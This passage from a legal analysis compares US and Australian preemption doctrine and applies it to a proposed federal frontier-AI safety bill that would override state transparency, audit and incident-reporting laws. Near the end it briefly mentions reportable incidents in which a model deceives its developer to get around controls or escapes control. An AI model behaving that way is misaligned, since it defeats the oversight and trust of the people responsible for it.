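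The presumption against preemption has never guaranteed that a state law will survive, and Illinois lost most of *Rice* itself. The justices have also narrowed the presumption. In *Locke* they declined to apply it to state tanker rules, because the federal government had regulated shipping for so long. In *Puerto Rico v Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), they dropped it where Congress has written an express preemption clause.

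The federal Bankruptcy Code kept Puerto Rico's public utilities, which could not pay their debts, from using the procedure open to cities in the states, so Puerto Rico passed its own law for restructuring the debts. The Code bars states from making such laws, and the Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that Puerto Rico counted as a state for that purpose and that its law could not stand. Justice Thomas wrote that because the Code had an express preemption clause, the Court would not apply any presumption against preemption and would look at the "plain wording".

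Not every lower court applied this to all express clauses. In *Shuker v Smith & Nephew* (2018), a case about an artificial hip, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia said it would keep applying the presumption to subjects that states have historically regulated. The majority in *Monsanto* did not mention the presumption, although product safety is one of those subjects.

Some justices doubt that the presumption against preemption should apply even where Congress has written no preemption clause. Four of them argued in *PLIVA* that the Supremacy Clause itself counts against the presumption, because it ends with the words "to the Contrary notwithstanding". Eighteenth-century lawyers used such phrases to tell judges not to strain to reconcile two laws.

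### Less inference from purposes

Justice Thomas has also been the leading critic of obstacle preemption. In *Wyeth* he agreed that Levine should win but rejected the majority's inquiry into what Congress had wanted, reasoning that only the text that both houses pass and the president signs is law. The Court has moved somewhat toward that view.

In *Virginia Uranium v Warren* (2019), a mining company challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining and lost by six votes to three. Federal law lets states regulate mining on private land but puts the safety of milling the ore and storing the waste under a federal commission. The company argued that Virginia was really worried about milling and storage. Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, said that a litigant must point to something in the Constitution or a statute to establish preemption, and that "some brooding federal interest"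 is never enough. Three more justices agreed with the result but would not join his wider remarks about legislative motive.

A majority of the Court adopted the idea in *Kansas v Garcia* (2020). Three men had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took restaurant jobs, and Kansas convicted them of identity theft and similar offenses. They argued that federal immigration law left it to federal prosecutors to punish unauthorized workers. Justice Alito, writing for five justices, held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined the opinion but wrote separately that the Court should abandon obstacle preemption entirely.

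The majority in the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) took the same approach. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries, and sued Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the bomber. An appeals court held that federal law displaces every such claim arising from combat, reasoning that because Congress had kept the government's own immunity for combat, it must have wanted to keep state law off the battlefield.

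Thomas wrote for the six justices who reversed. No federal statute barred the claim, and the Army had concluded that Fluor broke its instructions, so a state duty of care would have reinforced the military's own rules. Thomas quoted a 1988 decision: "There is no federal pre-emption in vacuo". Alito, who had written *Garcia*, dissented with Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the war power to the federal government alone, and that state tort law may not intrude on it even if no statute says so. He added that the presumption against preemption does not apply there.

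*Hencely* leaves obstacle preemption in place. The majority distinguished *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), the leading case on defense contractors, but did not overrule it, and *Boyle* allows preemption where state law would frustrate the "specific objectives" of federal legislation. Impossibility preemption also remains. In *Martin v United States* (2025), the justices unanimously restated that state law must yield when a person cannot comply with both state and federal law.

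The next test is *Suncor v Boulder County*, in which Boulder County, Colorado, is suing oil companies in state court over the effects of climate change. One question before the US Supreme Court is how far federal law preempts such lawsuits (Bomboy 2026, *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*). After the argument on October 5, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open. The Court had not ruled by early December.

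### Does the 1979 pairing hold?

| American test | Leading cases | Nearest Australian test | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | *Puerto Rico v Franklin*, *Monsanto* | A clause stating that the Commonwealth law is complete, or an express immunity as in *Bayside* | The American clause may leave matching state duties alone |
| Field preemption | *Rice*, *Arizona*, *Locke* | Covering the field | American courts may also rely on a dominant federal interest |
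| Impossibility | *Florida Lime*, *PLIVA* | Direct inconsistency, where nobody can obey both laws | *PLIVA* extends to a company that needs an agency's permission |
| Obstacle preemption | *Hines*, *Geier*, *Wyeth* | Direct inconsistency, where the state law would alter, impair or detract from the Commonwealth law | American judges compare the state law with Congress's purposes, Australian judges with the Commonwealth law's operation |

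The field row of the table supports Murray-Jones, as the likeness between *Arizona* and *Hume v Palmer* shows.

The American obstacle test can displace a state law even when the national law is not meant to be complete, so it does not fully match the Australian test of covering the field. Murray-Jones grouped the two because a national law that is meant to be complete also displaces any state law that could obstruct it. In *Geier*, the car safety statute left most state lawsuits alone, but the airbag claim still failed. In *Arizona*, the Court applied both American tests to one state statute. It struck down the registration crime because Congress had occupied that field, and a separate crime of working without authorization because it was an obstacle to Congress's choice to punish employers and not workers.

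The Australian case most like that second ruling is *Dickson*, in which Victoria had criminalized conduct that the Commonwealth offense left lawful, and the High Court treated this as a direct conflict. *Telstra* is similar. Murray-Jones wrote before both cases and doubted that Dixon's "alter, impair or detract" test was really distinct from covering the field, so he had less reason to separate the two tests' American counterparts.

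A dominant federal interest is also not enough under section 109, which requires an actual Commonwealth law. An Australian contractor making the argument that Alito accepted in *Hencely* would have to rely on the Commonwealth's exclusive powers or on some implied limit on the states.

### Differences that could change a result

The presumption against preemption matters when a judge is undecided. Australian law has only a weak equivalent. Dixon's wording in *Ex parte McLean* could suggest that a state law survives only if the Commonwealth law was meant to add to it, but Murray-Jones notes that in *Tasmanian Steamers v Lang* (1938) the High Court put the burden on whoever challenges the state law. That rule decides who loses when the arguments are evenly balanced, whereas *Rice* requires the purpose to preempt to be "clear and manifest".

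The Northern Territory balloon case is a fair test because the judges were so closely divided over how to read the legislation. An American court applying the presumption would probably have let the prosecution proceed, because workplace safety is a traditional state concern. The company would have cited *Locke* in reply, since national governments have regulated aviation almost from the start. That argument has succeeded in the United States. In *Abdullah v American Airlines* (1999), a case about passengers hurt in turbulence, a federal appeals court held that federal law occupies the whole field of aviation safety standards, but that passengers may still claim damages under state law. Justice Edelman drew nearly the same line twenty years later in his dissent in the balloon case.

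The outcome of a case like *Geier* could depend on how much weight the judge gives to purposes that Congress never enacted. The majority relied heavily on the regulators' statements that they wanted a mix of safety devices. An Australian judge would ask what legal effect the safety standard had. If it gave manufacturers a right to choose, a state duty to fit airbags would impair that right, as the New South Wales discrimination law impaired the insurer's freedom to use its own judgment in *Goulden*. If the standard merely did not require airbags, the state could probably require them. The judge would use the regulators' explanation only to help decide which of these the standard meant.

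The American and Australian tests differ less than their names suggest. Dixon considered the purpose of the Commonwealth's wreck-removal power in *The Kakariki*, and the US Supreme Court now expects a purpose to be evident in the statute's text. In a separate opinion in *Monsanto*, Justice Thomas went further and questioned whether an agency's action can preempt state law at all, since the Supremacy Clause refers to "Laws" and agencies do not pass them. No other justice joined him. Australian courts, by contrast, have long let valid regulations and awards override state law.

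Australian judges have on the whole been more willing than American judges to infer that federal law covers a field. When Continental Air Lines refused to hire the pilot Marlon Green because he was Black, he relied on Colorado's anti-discrimination law. In *Colorado Anti-Discrimination Commission v Continental Air Lines* (1963), the airline argued that federal aviation and labor law left no room for the state law, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Deborah Wardley, also a pilot, defeated a similar argument in Australia. But in *Viskauskas v Niland* the High Court found a covered field, although the Commonwealth's Racial Discrimination Act was neither long nor especially detailed. An American court would start from the presumption against preemption and look for a pervasive federal scheme or a dominant federal interest before finding that federal law occupied the field.

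American judges disagree about when federal law fully occupies a field. Kalshi, a company that lets people trade on the results of sports and other events, and its competitors argue that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal agency, alone oversees federally licensed markets. Nevada's gambling regulators disagree, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets, Nevada Take Preemption Odds to Appeals Court* (2026). Reason's *Fourth Circuit Panel Splits Three Ways on Kalshi Preemption* reported that when another appeals court took up a Kalshi case, its three judges produced four opinions.

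### Do the two countries' courts cite each other?

Australian judges have cited American decisions from the beginning. In *D'Emden v Pedder* (1904), a federal official in Tasmania refused to put a state tax stamp on the receipt for his salary. The High Court ruled for him and drew on *McCulloch v Maryland* (1819), in which the US Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank. In the *Engineers' Case* (1920), the High Court abandoned the doctrine it had built on *D'Emden* and warned against relying on American precedent to interpret the Australian Constitution. Barristers still used American cases, as Dixon did in *Clyde Engineering* (1926).

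American citations of Australian preemption cases are hard to find. The Supreme Court's opinions in *Hencely*, *Montgomery* and *Monsanto* cite no Australian case. The justices argued about foreign federations in *Printz v United States* (1997), one of the decisions behind the anticommandeering rule that New Jersey used in *Murphy*. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed to Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, where member states carry out central laws. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that such comparisons were inappropriate for interpreting a constitution, though relevant to writing one.

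## What would the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause do to state safety laws?

The preemption clause in section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers, and federal duties elsewhere in the bill would replace those requirements. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive. American courts start with the text of a preemption clause, so beyond that the result depends on a few loosely drafted words, especially "new".

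### What the bill would require

Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold that the states also use, and a developer's duties grow with its size.

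| Size | Who counts | Main duties | When they start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone above the computing threshold | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports | Transparency reports at once; most incident reports when the Commerce Department opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days |
| Large | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly audit; regular summaries of risks from in-house use; ownership filing | One year after enactment, except the risk summaries, which need the reporting channel |
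| Very large | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | One year after Commerce licenses the first verifier able to take the work |

The bill sets a much lower revenue threshold for large developers than the states' $500 million a year, but it adds a spending test, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

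Developers must report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents even if nobody is hurt, while the state laws count them only if someone is killed or injured. Developers who breach these transparency and reporting duties face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day is a separate violation. Unlike the states' largest fines, this penalty applies to frontier developers of every size.

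The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, has an outsider check whether the company has followed its own framework. Very large developers must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, but it does not have to adopt them. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

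The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a renewable final order lasting 90 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could bring up to ten years in prison. This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the administration instead used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who works at the law and AI research institute LawAI, described this as a hasty use of powers not designed for AI.

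State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal Act. They could not start a suit while the US Attorney General was suing the same developer for the same violation, and a later federal suit would pause theirs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described a similar arrangement in the June draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers".

### What states could no longer do

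Section 9 bars a state or local government from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers with respect to any Covered Subject Area". It defines three such areas:

- Risk transparency is a developer's disclosure of how it manages catastrophic risks, of its safety test results, or of a model's characteristics where these relate to catastrophic risk.
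- Third-party auditing and verification covers outside assessment of a developer's risk management and of its compliance with rules on catastrophic risk. It includes any requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model.
- Incident reporting is a developer's reporting of safety or security incidents to any government body.

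States would keep authority over four kinds of law. They could apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could regulate people and companies that use or deploy AI, as long as the rules put no duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models. They could also protect minors from harms caused by AI and set rules for AI that state governments buy or use.

A state law needs one of these savings only if it falls within a covered subject. Section 9 would not clearly bar a state from banning the release of any model that could help someone make a nerve agent, because the ban would restrict what a company may sell without requiring any disclosure, audit or report. The developer would have to argue implied preemption, even though the ban would burden it far more than a 72-hour reporting deadline. A state licensing system would be easier to defeat, because the auditing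 subject mentions approval as a condition of release.

The bill would also displace some state law outside section 9. If a model causes a catastrophe, the licensed verifier that assessed it would be immune from suit under federal and state law, except for a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. A victim could not rely on the saving for general laws to sue the verifier for negligence, because that saving limits only section 9.

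### What "new" means

The bill does not define "new", and a court could understand the word in at least three ways.

"New" could refer to time. Section 9 would then stop only obligations that states created after the bill became law, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all survive. California would point out that the June draft also barred states from "continuing in effect" a covered law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary. The sponsors dropped those words and added "new". But *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. The standard would not be uniform if three states kept their laws and the other 47 could not pass their own.

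"New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. States could then keep any duty that matched a federal one, as they can under the pesticide statute in *Monsanto*. California could still require a large developer to publish a framework, since one document might satisfy both laws, and could seek its own fine if the company published nothing. But this reading would let state officials sue under state law at any time, which would undermine the bill's limits on suits by state and federal officials over the same conduct.

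Third, "new" could describe any obligation that the state law itself creates, as opposed to duties the developer already had, such as the duty not to commit fraud. All three state laws would then lose their rules on the covered subjects. A judge would probably prefer this reading because it fits the exception for general laws and the sponsors' stated aim.

The word "new" is still a risk for the sponsors, because a judge who read statutes as literally as the Supreme Court did in *Montgomery* might give the word its everyday meaning. Congress could avoid the problem by deleting it or by copying the pesticide statute's phrase, "in addition to or different from".

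### Which state duties would survive?

The table assumes that "new" does not spare existing laws.

| State duty | Result under section 9 | Federal duty in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (all three states) | Displaced | The same, for large developers |
| Follow the published framework (all three) | Arguable | The same, for large developers |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model (all three) | Displaced | The same, for all frontier developers |
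| Send the state summaries of risks from in-house use (all three) | Displaced | Summaries to Commerce, for large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents (all three) | Displaced | Report to Commerce within 72 hours |
| Report imminent danger within 24 hours (all three) | Displaced | Report to law enforcement within 24 hours |
| Hire an outside auditor each year (Illinois) | Displaced | The same, for large developers |
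| Do not punish whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Preserved | None |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (California and Illinois) | Probably preserved | None |
| File an ownership statement and pay a fee (New York and Illinois) | Arguable | Similar filing and fee to Commerce, for large developers |

Whether the Act would preempt SB 53's duty to follow a framework is arguable, because following a framework is different from publishing it. California could argue that it may still fine a company for ignoring the framework that federal law requires it to publish. The developer would reply that SB 53 refers to a framework published under SB 53, and that no such document exists once the state can no longer require it. The dispute would have little practical effect, because a state attorney general who had opted in could sue for the same failure under the federal Act.

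### Whistleblowers and owners

The bill has no whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, criticizes this omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The June draft had such a section, but it protected only people who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considered that protection nearly worthless, because state law already covered such reports and a company could endanger the public without breaking any law.

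State whistleblower rules matter more if Congress passes none of its own, and section 9 would probably not preempt them. It covers disclosures and reports by a developer, and assessments by outsiders such as auditors. An employee who warns the attorney general about a dangerous model is not a developer making a report. The company might argue that a ban on punishing the employee still imposes an obligation "with respect to" incident reporting, but the Supreme Court has not read that phrase so broadly. In *Dan's City Used Cars v Pelkey* (2013), a man sued a towing company that had disposed of his car. Federal law displaced state laws related to truckers' services "with respect to the transportation of property", and the justices unanimously held that those words narrowed the clause enough for the lawsuit to proceed.

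Some parts of the state whistleblower rules are more vulnerable. Protection for reporting a breach of the state's frontier law would mean little if most of that law no longer operated, though protection for reporting a serious danger would remain fully useful. California also requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who have used their internal reporting channel. A company could argue that these updates are disclosures about its risk management to an "other person", a phrase in the preemption clause's transparency subject. A court might strike out the update requirement and keep the rest.

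It is less clear whether the clause would preempt the ownership filings in New York and Illinois. A list of owners does not show how a company manages catastrophic risk, so the filing falls outside the transparency subject. The auditing subject mentions "registration", but only as an example of a requirement that relates to reducing catastrophic risks. New York could argue that its filing only gives officials a contact, and is an administrative requirement rather than a "substantive" obligation.

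The developer's best answer is in another part of the bill, Section 4, which creates a federal filing under the heading "Registration and disclosure". The filing carries a fee and a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times the states' penalty. Developers would have to give the same kind of information the states require, including the names of people who own 5 percent or more of a private company. The June draft had no such filing, and the sponsors seem to have added it because New York and Illinois had one. A judge could conclude that "registration" means the same thing in both places and that Congress wanted developers to register once. I expect the state filings would be preempted, but a well-prepared state could win.

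### General laws and laws aimed at AI

The saving for general laws covers only laws that are "generally applicable" and do not "target artificial intelligence developers". Ordinary negligence and fraud law easily meets both conditions. The second condition addresses some of Just Security's criticism of the White House's vaguer wording.

A general law with an AI amendment, such as the Illinois Whistleblower Act, is still hard to classify, because it is general if a court looks at the whole Act but targets AI developers if the court looks only at the amendment.

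A legislature might also avoid the word AI, for example with a reporting rule for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year training software, but the law would probably still be preempted. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does, based on cases such as *National Meat Association v Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, while federal law barred states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Bullock was writing about the June draft, but the reasoning applies equally well to a law that "targets" developers without naming them.

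Just Security also doubts that general law protects the public much. Companies argue that general law makes AI statutes unnecessary, then argue in court that it does not apply to them. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, developers have said that chatbots are services, so product liability law does not cover them, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use chatbots for therapy. If judges accept those arguments, the general laws that the clause preserves would give victims nothing. States could still change their general law, as long as the change did not single out AI developers.

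### Could smaller developers escape both sets of rules?

Section 9 protects more companies from state laws than the rest of the bill regulates. Its definition of a developer includes any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations.

For risk transparency and most auditing rules, this mismatch may do little harm. Both subjects depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a state law about smaller models would fall outside that definition. The bill would also still require transparency and incident reports from smaller frontier developers.

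The clause could leave a gap in incident reporting. That subject includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no requirement that the incident be catastrophic. If a state required the developer of a symptom-checking chatbot to report dangerous medical advice to the health department, section 9 might block that requirement even though the developer would owe no federal report. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of this kind of overreach into patient and consumer safety. The state could reasonably reply that the subject's heading is "Frontier AI incident reporting", and that a company running its own chatbot is also a deployer, which states may regulate. Adding the word "catastrophic" to limit the incidents covered would be a simpler solution.

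A second group of companies would lose duties because they meet the state definitions but not the federal one. For example, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $400 million on AI over three years would count as large under New York's law but not under the FRONTIER Act. It would no longer have to publish a framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. Few companies are in this position today because training a frontier model costs so much, but the number could grow as training gets cheaper.

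The Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring its developer under the federal duties.

### When the state duties would stop

The bill does not specify an effective date, and an American statute without one normally takes effect on the day it becomes law. Section 9 would therefore take effect immediately, while most of the federal duties would begin later.

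Suppose the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027. That day, California would lose its power to require frameworks and incident reports. Developers would immediately have to publish transparency reports and tell law enforcement about imminent dangers. They would have nowhere to send other incident reports until Commerce opened its channel, which could be as late as December 28. Developers would not need a federal framework or audit until July 1, 2028, so for a year a company could drop its published framework without breaking state or federal law. Illinois's audit duty, due to start on January 1, 2028, would never begin.

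The licensed verifiers would come even later, probably not before 2029, because Commerce must first write rules and issue licenses. Americans for Responsible Innovation emphasizes this delay, saying the verification market will take years to set up. But no state requires an outsider to judge whether a framework is adequate, so the public would lose nothing it has now while Commerce built that system. The year without frameworks and the months without most incident reports are more serious losses. Congress could prevent them by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one begins.

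### The June draft, the Senate talks and Anthropic's bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, had a very different preemption clause. It would have banned state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years, while the FRONTIER Act's clause has no expiry date. Development included setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's federal transparency and audit sections would also have expired after three years.

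Bullock thought the June clause would displace much more than the three frontier laws, likely including a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's replacement AI law, and AB 2013, a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office agreed about AB 2013, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

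Most of these laws would be safer from preemption under the FRONTIER Act. AB 2013 requires disclosure, but its summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Texas ban requires no disclosure, audit or report, and the Act's saving clause for minors would protect much of it anyway. The narrower preemption clause won over some skeptics, including Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies. Purser had concerns about the June draft but, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, called its successor the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

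Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text, so nobody outside the talks could compare its preemption clause with section 9.

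Anthropic, one of the companies that all these bills would regulate, confidentially circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web (October 2026), in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a license and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order in court afterward. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

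### Is one national rule worth the loss of state ones?

Supporters mainly argue for uniformity. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, prefers clear national standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must be preemptive because patchworks are costly and confusing.

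The three frontier laws are weak evidence for this because they are so similar. The argument is stronger as a prediction, since Illinois has already added an audit requirement and a fourth or fifth state could easily add a conflicting one. Developers also have to send similar reports to several governments, but the cost is small for companies with billions in revenue.

Bullock makes a stronger case for federal regulation, based on what Washington can do and states cannot. A company can comply with SB 53 with a vague framework, such as xAI's, which Bullock cites, whereas the Commerce Department could write minimum standards. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Federal licensing could remove those who were. These are good reasons to pass federal duties but not to preempt state ones, because Congress could enact the same duties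 and let the states add to them. Preemption is a concession in a political bargain, and Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it before Trahan agreed.

Critics of that bargain worry most about its effect on future state laws. Bullock expects AI to become more dangerous and states to respond with tougher laws in the next few years, since they have passed laws much more easily than Congress has. On this view, preemption could lock in rules designed for the models of 2026. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the June draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

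The sponsors reply that Commerce must review its framework rules every year, so the federal standard can become stricter without another Act. That depends on the Secretary of Commerce wanting stricter rules, and Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Trahan's office compared the June draft's joint enforcement to the Clean Air Act. But that statute generally lets states set tougher limits on factories than the federal ones, while the FRONTIER Act would let state officials enforce the federal rule but not set stricter ones.

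Bullock did accept that Congress could displace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports if it replaced them with strong federal versions, which Bullock called "one-to-one preemption". The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. The main departures are the delay before the federal duties start, the broad definition of incident reporting and the unclear meaning of "new", and Congress could fix all three with short amendments. A permanent ban is harder to defend on these terms, because it also blocks state rules that might later be needed on the same subjects.

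The FRONTIER Act would impose substantial federal duties, so Just Security's complaint that the White House wanted states to withdraw in return for almost nothing does not apply to it. Just Security's preference for federal-state cooperation is closer to what critics now want from the bill's sponsors, who offer states a role in enforcing the standard but not in setting it.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

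The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House in early December, weeks before it would lapse. Senate talks had stalled by late September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had not yet agreed on a bill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill in 2027, they could rewrite section 9.

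## What would happen to state safety laws if the national law were silent?

If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act without section 9, the part about state law, judges would have to work out from the federal duties alone how much of the California, New York and Illinois statutes remained in force. Australian judges would face the same question if their Parliament passed the same text and three Australian states already had those statutes. No court in either country has decided such a case, so the answers here are predictions from decided cases, and a sensible judge could easily disagree with some of them.

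Deleting the express preemption clause covering these duties would help the states in an American court even before it compared the state and federal laws. The states could then rely on the presumption against preemption, which does not apply where Congress has written an express clause. Australian judges give the states a smaller advantage, requiring only that whoever challenges a state law prove it is inconsistent with the national one.

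The laws of California, New York and Illinois each say that their duties are cumulative, meaning that they add to whatever other laws require. These statements would not protect those laws from being overridden, because judges in both Australia and the United States look for the intention of the national legislature.

### How wide is the field?

An Australian judge would need to decide what subject the national Act regulates, and there are at least three plausible descriptions.

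A developer would define the field as "frontier AI", meaning everything about how a company builds and releases these models. The states would then lose all of their frontier laws, including the whistleblower rules and the ownership filings. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not support a field that wide. Its duties concern catastrophic risk, and it has no rules on privacy, bias or a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice. It also lets a developer redact a published document to comply with "Federal or State law", which would be odd if Congress thought state law no longer applied to developers.

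A state would define the field as "consumer and workplace safety". The national Act would then be one safety law among many, as the aviation law was in the Northern Territory balloon case, and the states would lose none of their laws. This argument works well for general laws, such as those a state inspector would use to prosecute an AI company after an accident in its data center. It is weaker for the three state frontier laws. Unlike the territory's statute, which applied to every business, they apply to almost the same few companies as the federal bill and define a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way.

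"Catastrophic-risk reporting" best describes the subject of the bill's text, if the phrase includes outside checks on what developers report. The bill sets out who must report, how soon, which officials may read the reports, what a company may redact and who may sue. It also gives state attorneys general a limited role in enforcing the federal duties. This looks like a complete scheme in which Congress has already decided what part the states play. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte calls the bill a uniform national standard on these subjects, but that is weak evidence here because it describes the bill with section 9 included.

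An Australian court would probably choose this field and find that the Act is a complete statement of the law on it. In *Viskauskas v Niland*, the High Court found a covered field in a much shorter statute. An American court would probably not find the field occupied, because *Rice* requires a clear congressional purpose to displace state safety law. The Supreme Court found occupied fields in *Arizona* and *Locke*, but those cases concerned immigration and shipping. The national government has long controlled both, whereas the FRONTIER Act would be Congress's first law on frontier AI safety.

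### Reporting an incident

The federal deadline is 72 hours, the same as in New York and Illinois and shorter than California's 15 days, so a developer can obey all four laws by reporting everywhere within 72 hours. The 24-hour duty to report imminent danger is even easier to meet, since the federal version requires a report to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, and a call to the state police might satisfy both governments.

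The state duty also adds little to the developer's burden. Nearly every incident that must be reported to a state must also be reported to the Commerce Department, because the federal definition is wider. On the state forms, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description. Under *Jemena*, an Australian court would probably find that paperwork too trivial to create a conflict.

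A developer could make a better argument that state law undermines the federal bill's secrecy protections. An incident report might describe how thieves copied a model's weights, and the bill requires Commerce to show such reports only to staff with a specific need to know. The Illinois General Assembly text lets state officials share reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies after considering the risks. But the federal limit applies only to how Commerce handles its own copies, and doesn't entitle the company to keep the facts from anyone else. All three states also exempt incident reports from public records requests. The federal bill's only such exemption covers the verification materials in section 5, so an incident report might be easier to get under federal law than from California.

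The survival of state safety laws would therefore depend on whether the national law is complete. In Australia the closest case is *Hume v Palmer*, in which New South Wales lost its collision rules even though they copied the Commonwealth's. A judge who decided that the national law covered the whole field of catastrophic-risk reporting would void the state reporting duties, including California's, which has a longer deadline. In the United States a developer would rely on *Locke*, in which Washington State lost its accident-reporting rule to a similar federal duty. I think the states would narrowly win there, because federal regulation of AI lacks the long history that federal regulation of shipping had in *Locke*.

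The states would have been in a weaker position under the June draft of the federal legislation, which set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's list of incidents also left out a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A state that required a report within three days, or any report of deception, would have required more than Congress did. In Australia, a developer could have cited *Dickson* against such a law. In the United States, the developer would have needed to show, as Honda did in *Geier*, that there was a reason for giving companies the extra time. The sponsors removed most of the basis for that argument when they shortened the deadline to 72 hours and added deception to the list.

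### Hiring an auditor

Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act appeared 17 days later with a yearly audit requirement that matches the Illinois text word for word in places. Both set the same rules for the auditor's experience and independence and for publishing the results.

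One firm could probably do both audits in one visit. The Illinois audit covers slightly more, because the auditor checks compliance with all of the state's transparency rules, while the federal auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework. The extra work would cost the developer more but wouldn't change the federal auditor's work.

Very large developers would also need the federally licensed verifier to judge whether their framework is good enough. The verifier could approve a framework that the Illinois auditor found the company had ignored, and the two findings would not contradict each other. Neither can order the developer to change anything, so the developer would not face incompatible instructions.

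Illinois's ability to keep its audit would again depend mostly on whether the national law covered the field. An Australian judge might well conclude that Parliament had taken over the state's idea and meant to run it nationally. The same history helps Illinois in an American court. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that Congress knew about state lawsuits over drug labels and left them alone. Congress would have known about the Illinois audit too, since it borrowed the wording.

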